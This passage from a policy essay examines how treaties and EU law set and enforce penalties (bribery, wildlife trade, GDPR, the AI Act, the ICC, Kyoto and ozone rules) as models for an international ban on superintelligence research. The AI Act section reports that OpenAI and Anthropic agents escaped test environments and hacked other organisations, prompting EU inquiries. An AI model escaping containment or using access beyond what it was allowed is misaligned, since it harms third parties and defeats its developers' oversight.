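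That left the Working Group, which expressed "serious concerns" about the decision in January 2007 and two months later ordered a review of Britain outside the normal schedule. Its October 2008 report was unusually harsh. Britain was still relying on bribery statutes from 1889, 1906 and 1916, and had not convicted one company of foreign bribery in almost ten years under the convention. The group warned that if this continued, foreign businesses and development banks might need to take extra precautions before dealing with British companies.

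Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. It raised the maximum prison term from seven years to ten and made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures. The review surely helped, because ministers could hardly claim that the old law was good enough. How much it helped is uncertain, as the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, had recommended changes since 1998 and the BAE affair had embarrassed the government at home.

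The Saudi investigation never reopened. BAE paid $400 million in the United States in 2010 after pleading guilty to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls. In Britain it admitted only to poor accounting over a radar sale to Tanzania, and a judge fined it £500,000.

Peer review led Britain to adopt a better statute, but did not bring about the prosecution at the centre of the dispute. It has been less successful in addressing the underlying problem of political pressure on prosecutors. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023) shows that the group was still concerned about Britain's "lack of progress on Article 5-related issues" more than sixteen years after the SFO dropped the case.

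### The United States stops, then partly restarts

The penalty BAE paid in the United States shows how much the system depended on one enforcer. The US Justice Department could still pursue companies whose own governments did not, because the FCPA covers many foreign companies that raise money or do business in the United States.

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most FCPA enforcement. He said the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster", according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. He argued that prosecuting American exporters gives an advantage to foreign rivals who keep paying bribes, which had also worried exporters in the 1970s.

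The Justice Department ended the pause early, on 9 June 2025, by issuing new guidelines. Prosecutors should now prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security, as well as serious misconduct such as large, concealed bribes. While reviewing its existing cases, the department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It also released several companies early from settlements and dismissed charges against two individuals just before their trial.

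Cases against companies have been scarce since then. In the second half of 2025, two companies reached agreements with the department and a third was indicted, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). McBride, in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, found only one corporate action for 2026 on the department's list, last updated in July. In that case, Scoular, whose customs brokers had paid more than $400,000 in bribes at the Mexican border, agreed to a settlement of over $10 million. The case fitted the new priorities well because some of the money had reached people connected with cartels, although Scoular's staff didn't know it.

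The department also declined in March 2026 to prosecute Balt, a French medical device maker that had reported its own bribes. Balt gave up $1.2 million in profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, started no such cases in 2025 or the first half of 2026, according to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

Individuals have had less of a reprieve. In August 2026 a New York jury convicted a former investment banker, Asante Berko, over a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana, and in October the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Two more men pleaded guilty that month, one of them over ten years after prosecutors first charged him, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Bribes that companies pay today could also lead to charges under a later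 president, since prosecutors normally have five years to bring them. The prospect of later charges would be less reassuring under an AI ban, because the laboratory would have built the system by then.

It is debatable whether the American policy violates Article 5. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) points out that the Justice Department had generally not considered American economic interests when deciding whether to open a case, and contrasts the new guidelines with the article's wording. In the department's defence, any prosecutor with limited staff must choose between cases, and the convention allows choices made for professional reasons. Prioritising large and well-hidden bribes clearly qualifies. It is much harder to justify prioritising bribes that hurt American companies on professional grounds, because protecting those companies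 is plainly a national economic interest.

### What the other parties could do about it

They could do very little. At the Working Group's meeting in March 2025, American officials explained the pause, other parties expressed concern, and the group asked the United States to report back in June. The order was only a month old, so a mild response was reasonable. The International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports that Bonucci and two former chairs of the group also wrote to the US Attorney General, arguing that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes.

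By August 2026, Bonucci and Daniel saw no sign of a return to the old level. The United States had visibly cut its caseload and its involvement in the Working Group. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, likewise concludes that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

The timing of the reviews did not help, because the group had finished its Phase 4 work on the United States in October 2022, when it adopted its conclusions on the follow-up report, and it is still designing Phase 5. It can ask questions between phases, and it could order an extra review, as it did with Britain. But the threat that worked on Britain, to warn others to do business with its companies only after extra checks, would be much less credible against the United States. Few banks or governments could treat all American companies as suspect, and criticism for weak enforcement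 won't embarrass an administration that regards foreign bribery enforcement as a handicap.

Bonucci and Daniel also see a weakness in the group's reliance on figures that governments report about themselves. A government that stops looking for bribery will report fewer cases, but only after a delay. They want Phase 5 to also use information from journalists, lawyers and campaigners, and to judge each country by its current direction rather than its past reputation. Otherwise, a country that earned a lighter review through years of good work could abandon that work before anyone checked. Both proposals seem sensible and cheap, but they would only reveal a retreat sooner.

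Other countries have taken over some of the work. British, French and Swiss authorities announced a joint taskforce in March 2025, although it has no powers of its own. In late 2025 France settled a case in coordination with Estonia and Ukraine. In May 2026 Britain agreed its first deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery in five years. Governments still want to join the convention. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied in 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister has announced that his country has completed its accession, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Сибіга*.

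The substitution works partly because foreign bribery always involves at least two countries, and the money often passes through a third. Britain can prosecute an American company for failing to prevent bribery in Ghana if the company does part of its business in Britain. An AI laboratory, however, could carry out a forbidden training run entirely within its own country, using its own staff and chips. If its government refused to act, foreign prosecutors would have fewer grounds for claiming jurisdiction and hardly any way to get the evidence.

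### Wildlife laws in three categories

The 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) checks national law more narrowly and backs the check with a stronger threat. It controls trade in about 41,000 species of animals and plants, mostly through export and import permits. Article VIII requires each party to penalise illegal trade in these species, or possession of them, or both, and to provide for confiscation. The article sets no prison term or fine and doesn't require the penalties to be criminal.

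By 1992 it was clear that many parties to CITES had no adequate law, so the parties set up the National Legislation Project. The Secretariat checks each country's legislation against four minimum requirements. The law must name the authorities that issue permits and give scientific advice, ban trade that breaks the treaty, penalise that trade, and let officials confiscate the goods.

CITES's *Legislative status table* (2025) places a country in Category 1 if its law generally meets all four requirements, Category 2 if it meets one to three, and Category 3 if it meets none. More than half of the roughly 185 parties are now in Category 1, but dozens are still in the lower two categories over thirty years after the project began.

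The checking can be slow. Bahrain came under the treaty in November 2012 and published a law in March 2021. The Secretariat analysed the law in July 2023 and asked for clarifications. In February 2025, Bahrain was still in Category 2.

A grade also gives other countries less information than an OECD report does, because it depends on what the statute allows. A country can stay in Category 1 even if its police ignore smuggling and its judges hand out tiny fines. CITES has other procedures for countries with serious enforcement problems. A similar project for an AI ban could quickly show which countries had made forbidden training a crime, but not whether any of them would prosecute their own leading company.

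### Losing trade for lack of a law

A country that fails to legislate can lose its legal wildlife trade. According to CITES, in 2013 the parties instructed the Standing Committee, which runs the treaty between conferences, to recommend at its 66th meeting suspending commercial trade in listed species with certain parties that had still not adopted proper measures. Governments could plead exceptional circumstances. A suspension is formally only a recommendation, but the other parties generally follow it by refusing permits.

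This separates penalties from sanctions in a way that drafters of an AI treaty could copy. Each government decides how to punish smugglers, but it faces sanctions if it sets no punishment at all, even if no one has proved that a particular shipment was illegal. The ozone treaty also uses trade measures against states, for different reasons.

Fiji changed its law under this pressure. It joined CITES in 1997 without passing legislation to carry it out, and it was one of the world's largest exporters of live coral for aquariums. In 2002 the Standing Committee recommended that other parties suspend trade with Fiji. Before the end of the year, Parliament passed the Endangered and Protected Species Act, which set fines and prison terms for illegal trade, and the committee withdrew its recommendation. The recommendation almost certainly prompted the law, since Fiji had gone five years without one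 and then passed it within months.

The threat has worked less well elsewhere. Somalia and Mauritania were suspended in 2004 for lack of legislation and remained so for more than a decade. Somalia barely had a functioning government for much of that time, and neither country had a legal wildlife trade large enough to make a new law urgent. The sums at stake are modest even worldwide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*, legal trade in listed species was worth about $11.6 billion in total from 2016 to 2020, most of it in plants.

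A suspension of AI chip sales would hurt much more, at least for a country that buys its chips abroad. It would do little to a country that designs or makes them.

CITES has used a suspension against a rich country at least once. In 1992 the Standing Committee recommended one against Italy, then among the world's five or six largest economies, because its controls were poor. Italy tightened its rules, and the committee lifted the suspension the next year. Italy could afford to lose the trade, so embarrassment probably mattered as much as money. The United States and China are both in Category 1, so the procedure for missing laws offers no evidence of how other countries would treat a superpower that refused to pass one.

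## When the international rule sets the penalty for people and companies

Unlike the OECD, the European Union can raise the maximum fines in national law, because its 27 members have agreed by treaty to accept EU laws. It has set maximum fines for misuse of personal data and for violations of its AI rules, and penalty floors for environmental crime and for breaches of EU sanctions. Few other international bodies have such power over penalties. The best known is the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty sets maximum prison terms.

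### Data protection before and after 2018

The EU's first general law on personal data, adopted in 1995, was a directive, so each government had to pass a national law to carry it out. It required sanctions for violations but left their type and size to governments. According to its preamble, "disparities could arise" between countries as a result.

By early 2018 the British data protection regulator could fine a company up to £500,000 and the Spanish regulator could fine slightly more, but the Irish regulator had to take a company to court to have any fine imposed.

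The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. A regulation applies in every member state without needing a national law to implement it. For violations of the core rules, such as using personal data without a legal basis, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For lesser violations, such as failing to report a data leak, the limit is €10 million or 2%.

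| Country | Largest fine the regulator could impose in early 2018 | A fine under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €300,000, or more to remove profits | H&M, €35.3 million (2020) |
| Spain | €600,000 | Google, €10 million (2022) |
| France | €3 million | Google, €50 million (2019) |
| United Kingdom | £500,000 | British Airways, £20 million (2020) |
| Ireland | None without a prosecution | Meta, €1.2 billion (2023) |

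The French regulator's fines against Google are probably the fairest comparison, because they punished the same company for similar conduct under both laws. In January 2014 the regulator fined Google €150,000, then the maximum for a first violation, largely for failing to explain to users what it did with their data. Five years later it fined Google €50 million, more than 300 times as much, for unclear explanations and for not getting valid consent to personalised advertising.

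By January 2026, regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). This total is rough, because some regulators keep their fines confidential and courts have overturned or reduced others on appeal. Nobody kept a comparable total for the years before 2018, but it must have been far smaller, since the fine against Meta alone is more than 2,000 times the old British maximum.

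### What else changed in 2018

The fine against Meta required the higher maximum, because no earlier data protection law in Europe allowed a fine close to that size. It is much harder to tell how much of the rest came from the new limits, because the GDPR changed several other things on the same day.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave the Irish regulator its first power to fine companies itself for breaking data protection rules. It required companies to report most data leaks within 72 hours, which alerted regulators to many cases they might never have found. It also covered foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and let non-profit groups complain on behalf of users. The Austrian group noyb filed four complaints against Google and Facebook's services on the day the regulation took effect.

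The companies also grew. Facebook's revenue nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022, so the same percentage would have produced a much larger fine. Governments could also raise their limits on their own. The French government had already increased its maximum to €3 million in 2016, though it knew by then that the GDPR was coming.

### Why the cases went to Ireland

The GDPR sets only the maximum fine. A national regulator decides whether to investigate and how large the fine is. If a company operates in several member states, the regulator in the country of its main European office takes the lead. Meta, Google, TikTok, Apple and Microsoft all chose Ireland, which had attracted them with low corporate taxes long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Complaints about them from all over Europe therefore went to one regulator, in a country of about five million people whose economy depends heavily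 on these companies.

One of noyb's first complaints concerned Facebook, which had claimed that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised advertising. The Irish regulator accepted this argument in its draft decision and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, mainly for poor explanations. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national regulators vote, overruled the Irish draft. The Irish regulator announced a €210 million fine over Facebook in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

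The record fine against Meta came about in the same way. Ireland wanted to order the company to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but did not propose a fine, so the board instructed it to add one. The fine was €1.2 billion, about a quarter of the maximum the GDPR allowed. Meta was fined because the board's vote was binding. If an AI treaty specified a fine of 4% of turnover but let the laboratory's home country decide each case, that country could decide not to fine the laboratory at all.

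Ireland now accounts for €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion total in fines, and for eight of the ten largest, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. But it has collected only a small part of this money, because the companies have challenged most of the largest fines in court. TikTok, for example, is appealing its €530 million fine. The EU has since adopted deadlines, normally 12 to 15 months, for investigations that involve several countries. These will apply from 2027.

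Britain shows how much the regulator matters even when the maximum fine hardly changes. It kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, but it has imposed just £65 million in fines since 2018, while EU fines have passed €7 billion, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. The comparison is a little unfair, since the largest technology companies have their European headquarters outside Britain. France is in much the same position, yet it has imposed about €1.1 billion, although that total includes fines under other privacy laws.

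Member states also kept some freedom over the penalties themselves. Article 84, reproduced in IITR's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 84*, leaves penalties other than the specified fines to national law but requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Prison terms for stealing data therefore still vary between countries. Denmark and Estonia, whose legal systems did not let regulators impose the specified fines, can leave the decision to their courts. Each country may also exempt its public authorities from fines. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would mean that the specified penalty did not apply to a government that built the forbidden system itself.

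### The AI Act's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for penalties between national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Article 99, each member state writes its own penalty rules for companies that sell or use AI systems, but the EU sets the maximum fines. Under Article 101, the Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission has exclusive powers to supervise these providers, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains.

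The maximum fines below come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The higher of the two amounts normally applies.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Who normally imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a prohibited way (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities |
| Breaking other main duties for AI systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
| Giving an authority false information (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities |
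| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

The division is less clear in practice. Since this summer's amendments, the Commission's AI Office has also overseen AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the newest ban, on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The law firm CMS expects that one product could lead to fines under both articles.

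Having the Commission regulate the largest developers avoids the Irish problem, because no company can choose its regulator by choosing where to put its office. Companies still have protection against unfair decisions. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent violation, and only after sending it the preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

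The Commission can also examine models itself and restrict access to them (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with many European customers, losing that market could cost far more than the fine. According to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the maximum fine for OpenAI would be just under €400 million, based on its 2025 turnover, and nobody in Brussels is currently considering banning a model.

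### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers under Article 101 took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had not fined anyone. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In other requests, the AI Office asked advanced developers about security and outside testing.

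Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, describes its earlier supervision as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he infers that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The more serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions about these incidents in the autumn. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A maximum fine is of little use if neither the regulator nor the company notices the violation.

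The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

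The Commission may have trouble showing that the EU's AI Act applies, because the law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not enforce the rules during testing, but the rules would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission also argues that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of developing their most capable models, so a badly contained test could itself show that a company had failed to meet that requirement.

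This exemption limits how useful the AI Act is as a guide to a ban on development. A laboratory that trained a superintelligent system in secret, kept it off the market and never lost control of it would have a strong argument that it had not broken the Act.

Political pressure is another difficulty. According to ZDFheute, an EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. American retaliation has a recent precedent. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the country.

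### Penalty floors

The EU has less power over prison sentences than over fines. Its treaties let it set "minimum rules" for certain crimes, and it usually does this through penalty floors.

In 2008 the EU adopted a directive that required criminal penalties for environmental offences such as illegal waste dumping, but set only a general standard for how severe they should be. When the Commission evaluated the directive in 2020, it found that prosecutors had won few cases and that sentences were often too low to deter offenders.

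The 2024 directive that replaced it therefore specifies how high the maximum penalties in national law must be. For the most serious intentional offences, such as illegal pollution that kills someone, the maximum prison term must be at least ten years. It must be at least eight years for environmental destruction on a very large scale, and five or three years for most other offences. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 5% of its worldwide turnover or €40 million for the more serious offences, and 3% or €24 million for the rest.

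The EU used the same method in another 2024 directive, on breaches of its own sanctions against countries such as Russia. Before then, the maximum fine for a company ranged from about €133,000 in one member state to €37.5 million in another, so an exporter could route a shipment through the country with the lowest fines. The directive requires maximum prison terms of at least five years for serious violations, such as selling weapons to a country under an arms embargo. For most of the offences, it again requires maximum company fines of at least 5% of turnover or €40 million.

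Each government may choose between the percentage and the fixed amount. Based on the figures behind ZDFheute's estimate, 5% of OpenAI's turnover would be roughly €650 million, but a country could comply by setting its maximum fine at €40 million. An AI treaty meant to affect large laboratories would have to require whichever amount is higher.

It's too early to know whether the EU's penalty floors lead to heavier sentences. Governments had until May 2025 to put the sanctions directive into national law, and more than half missed the deadline. The deadline for the environmental directive was May 2026. Denmark has an exemption from EU criminal law and isn't bound by either directive. Even within the EU, a penalty floor depends on national legislation and can fail to cover every member state.

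### Prison terms at the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, goes further than setting a minimum penalty, because the court itself tries and sentences people. Article 77 allows up to 30 years in prison, or life if the extreme gravity of the crime and the circumstances of the convicted person justify it. Judges can also impose a fine and confiscate the proceeds of the crime. The article does not set separate ranges for genocide and war crimes, so it leaves most of the choice of sentence to the judges.

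Governments could agree on the penalties in Article 77 of the Rome Statute only because Article 80 limits their effect. Some Arab and Caribbean states wanted the death penalty, while several others thought even life imprisonment was inhumane. Article 80 lets each country keep its own penalties for the same crimes, so a country may execute someone for genocide, or release him after twenty years, without violating the statute. The penalties in Article 77 apply only to the few people whom the International Criminal Court convicts.

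The International Criminal Court opened in 2002, and by the end of 2025 it had convicted only ten people of the crimes it was set up to try. It overturned one of these convictions on appeal. The other nine people, all convicted over conflicts in Africa, received sentences ranging from nine years, for destroying historic shrines in Timbuktu, to thirty years, for a Congolese militia commander.

The International Criminal Court's main problem is getting suspects arrested. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In September 2024 he visited Mongolia, which had a duty to arrest him because it is a member of the court. Mongolia gave him an official welcome instead. The judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the other members, who imposed no sanction.

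### What adding an AI crime would require

Treating some ASI research as a crime against humanity, as MIRI suggests, would need a new definition of that crime, because the existing one requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model may be reckless, but it isn't an attack in that sense. It would be clearer to create a separate crime, perhaps for knowingly training a system above an agreed computing limit. Article 77 of the Rome Statute would then supply the penalty automatically.

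Any member can propose an amendment. If there is no consensus, two-thirds of the members must vote for it, which means more than 80 countries. A new crime would apply only to members that ratified the amendment. If a member didn't ratify, the court could not try that crime when it was committed by the country's citizens or on its territory. A government could therefore protect its laboratory by not ratifying the amendment.

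This could take twenty years, as it did for the crime of aggression, and that would be far too slow for AI. Governments named aggression in the statute in 1998 but could not agree on a definition until 2010, and the court gained jurisdiction over it only in July 2018. Fewer than half of the members have accepted it. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed a crime of ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment, in September 2024, and the members had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

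Punishing companies would be harder still, because giving the International Criminal Court power over them would require ratification by seven-eighths of its members, or more than a hundred countries.

The United States and China have never joined the International Criminal Court. In principle the court could try an American engineer who trained a banned system in a member country that had accepted the new AI crime. It could also act if the Security Council referred a case, but both governments have a veto there. The court must also leave a case to national authorities unless they are unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely. So the AI crime would be most useful against a laboratory that its own government protects, which is also when the court is least likely to get custody of the suspect.

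### Specified penalties between rivals

The EU's penalties work as well as they do because its members let their courts apply EU law directly, even against their own governments, and let the Court of Justice fine governments that disobey. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum seekers. When Hungary refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's share of EU funds. An international AI agency would have no such payments to withhold from the United States or China.

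The European Commission has power over American companies because they want to sell in Europe. OpenAI would probably pay a fine to keep its European customers. A laboratory that worked only for the American or Chinese government would have no such reason to pay, and a treaty agency could fine it only if that government had agreed in advance to let foreigners punish its contractor. Each government would also suspect the agency of favouring the other.

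A penalty floor would suit rival powers better, because it doesn't need a common court. The United States and China could agree that each must set a maximum sentence of at least ten years in prison for a forbidden training run, and either could check whether the other had passed the law. The United States, China and Russia have already accepted a prison term in a treaty, the UN convention against organised crime, which defines a "serious crime" as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. But that figure mostly determines which crimes the treaty covers, and doesn't require countries to punish any of them more heavily.

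International bodies can also punish companies without a national court if they control something the companies want. The World Bank bars firms that commit fraud or corruption in its projects from its contracts, normally for at least three years, and four other development banks also apply its longer bans. Chinese firms are prominent on the list, and banning them did not require their government to prosecute them. The banks can do this because they lend the money for the projects. A treaty agency could do the same if it controlled the supply of advanced AI chips, but companies and the governments that regulate them currently control that supply.

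## Sanctions on states that are written in advance

Governments have sometimes agreed in advance what a state itself will lose if it breaks a treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose part of its next allowance. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take away a state's vote. A 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme included a snapback, a clause that restores earlier sanctions automatically unless a decision stops them.

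| Agreement | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Emissions above the limit | Enforcement branch of a committee | 1.3 times the excess off the next allowance; no selling of permits | No deduction so far; Canada left |
| Montreal Protocol, countries outside it | Not joining | Nobody, as the ban is automatic | Parties stop trading listed chemicals with them | Every country joined |
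| Montreal Protocol, parties in breach | A missed deadline or limit | Meeting of the parties | Help, then cautions, then loss of rights | Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Failure to correct a breach in time | Conference of all parties | Loss of rights; recommended collective measures | Syria had no vote from 2021 to 2026 |
| Resolution 2231 on Iran | A complaint by a participant in the nuclear deal | Nobody, unless the Security Council votes to keep the relief | Earlier UN sanctions return | Returned in September 2025; Russia and China don't recognise them |

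### Kyoto's deduction

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country had an allowance for the whole period and could buy permits from countries that had emitted less than their allowance. The compliance rules, published by the UN climate secretariat as UNFCCC (2005), created a committee with a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which applied the sanctions. The enforcement branch's ten members served as individuals rather than as government delegates, and no country had a veto.

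According to Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. It would also have to write a plan for meeting that reduced allowance, and it could no longer sell permits.

Suppose a country has an allowance of 1,000 million tonnes and emits 1,100 million. It loses 1.3 times the 100 million tonne excess, or 130 million tonnes, from its next allowance. If that allowance would have been 950 million tonnes, it falls to 820 million. The extra 30 million tonnes work like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year over five years.

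The deduction would come from an allowance that governments had not yet negotiated. A country that wanted 950 million tonnes and expected to lose 130 million could hold out for 1,080 million, and would still have 950 million after the deduction. It could also refuse to accept another limit, leaving nothing to deduct the 130 million from. And if it accepted the 820 million but went on emitting 1,100 million, its new excess would be 280 million and the next deduction 364 million. The debt could keep growing this way indefinitely without the country ever cutting its emissions.

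Japan and Russia refused a second emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol. Other countries agreed to theirs in Doha in December 2012, for the years 2013 to 2020, but the amendment didn't take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, because too few governments had ratified it earlier.

The ban on selling permits was easier to enforce, because every international transfer had to pass through an electronic log run by the climate secretariat. But a country over its limit usually needs to buy permits, so a ban on selling would have little effect on it. The enforcement branch could also bar countries with unreliable emissions records from trading, and the ban proved more useful against them. UNFCCC (2008) includes the branch's early decisions on Greece and Canada. Greece lost its trading rights in April 2008 and recovered them that November, after improving its records. Canada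 was late setting up its permit registry but fixed this before the hearing, so the branch closed the case. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost their trading rights too. They had spare permits to sell, and each corrected its reporting within about a year.

It was also doubtful whether the deduction was legally binding. Article 18 of the protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedures "entailing binding consequences". An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so a country that feared the penalty could avoid it by not ratifying. To prevent this, and to avoid years of waiting for ratifications, the parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision of their conference. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment in 2005 to remove the doubt, but the parties never adopted it. A country facing a deduction could therefore have made a decent case that it was only a recommendation.

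### Canada leaves

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, promising to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. The Conservative government that took office in 2006 considered the target unreachable, but it lacked a majority in Parliament, and in 2007 the opposition passed a law requiring ministers to prepare a plan to meet it. An environmental group sued over the government's inadequate plan, but in 2008 a federal judge ruled that the plan's adequacy was a matter for Parliament, not the courts, so the law implementing the treaty could not be enforced in court.

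In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said meeting the target would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for foreign permits. The protocol let any party leave a year after giving notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period its limit covered. The committee could compare a country's emissions with its allowance only after the period ended, so it never found Canada in breach.

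The deduction probably didn't drive Canada out. Canada had already said it would not accept a second limit, so it could have stayed in, missed the target and lost nothing except its reputation. By leaving, it avoided a formal finding against it and the pressure to buy permits. No other party imposed sanctions on it for leaving. Parliament, where the Conservatives now had a majority, repealed the 2007 law, and a court rejected a law professor's claim that the government had needed Parliament's approval to withdraw.

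A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that every country that still had an emissions limit in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met it, though nine needed permits from abroad. This is weak evidence that the sanctions worked. Many of the other countries were former communist states whose emissions had collapsed with their heavy industry in the 1990s, and no country that was determined to ignore the penalty stayed in the protocol.

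### Trade and aid under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Its harshest measure applies to countries that haven't joined. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the ban by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits.

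When most countries ban a useful chemical, a country outside the ban can normally attract the factories and sell to everyone else. Under the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties, it would instead lose customers and perhaps supplies. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992, probably for this reason. The limits also discourage leaving, because a party that withdraws becomes a non-party and faces the same losses.

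Poorer countries needed help as well as the threat of trade sanctions. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay for these countries to switch to other chemicals, and wealthy members have since contributed more than $4 billion. Developing countries also had until 2010 to give up CFCs, while rich ones had until 1996. China and India joined only after they had secured the fund. By 2009 every country in the United Nations was a party. The trade ban surely helped, but so did the money and the fact that chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell at a profit.

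In 1992, governments adopted a graded list of responses for parties that miss their targets under the treaty. The parties can give technical and financial help, then issue formal cautions, and finally suspend rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to receive aid. A country can report itself. A committee of ten governments examines the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides.

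The first hard case was Russia, which warned the other parties in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union. The parties offered help, but they wanted a detailed phase-out plan first, and they told Russia to restrict its exports largely to other former Soviet states. The meeting adopted the decision even though Russia objected to the restriction. Russia was formally too rich to use the treaty's fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, another international fund, and from individual governments, which helped pay to close the factories. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

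The export limits kept Russian CFCs from undercutting producers elsewhere, but the money was probably decisive, since the Russian government admitted the problem and wanted to solve it. The same treatment might work on an AI laboratory that missed a deadline for dismantling its chips, but it would not work on a government that was secretly building ASI.

A more worrying breach came to light in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production over that time. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby used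 air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China.

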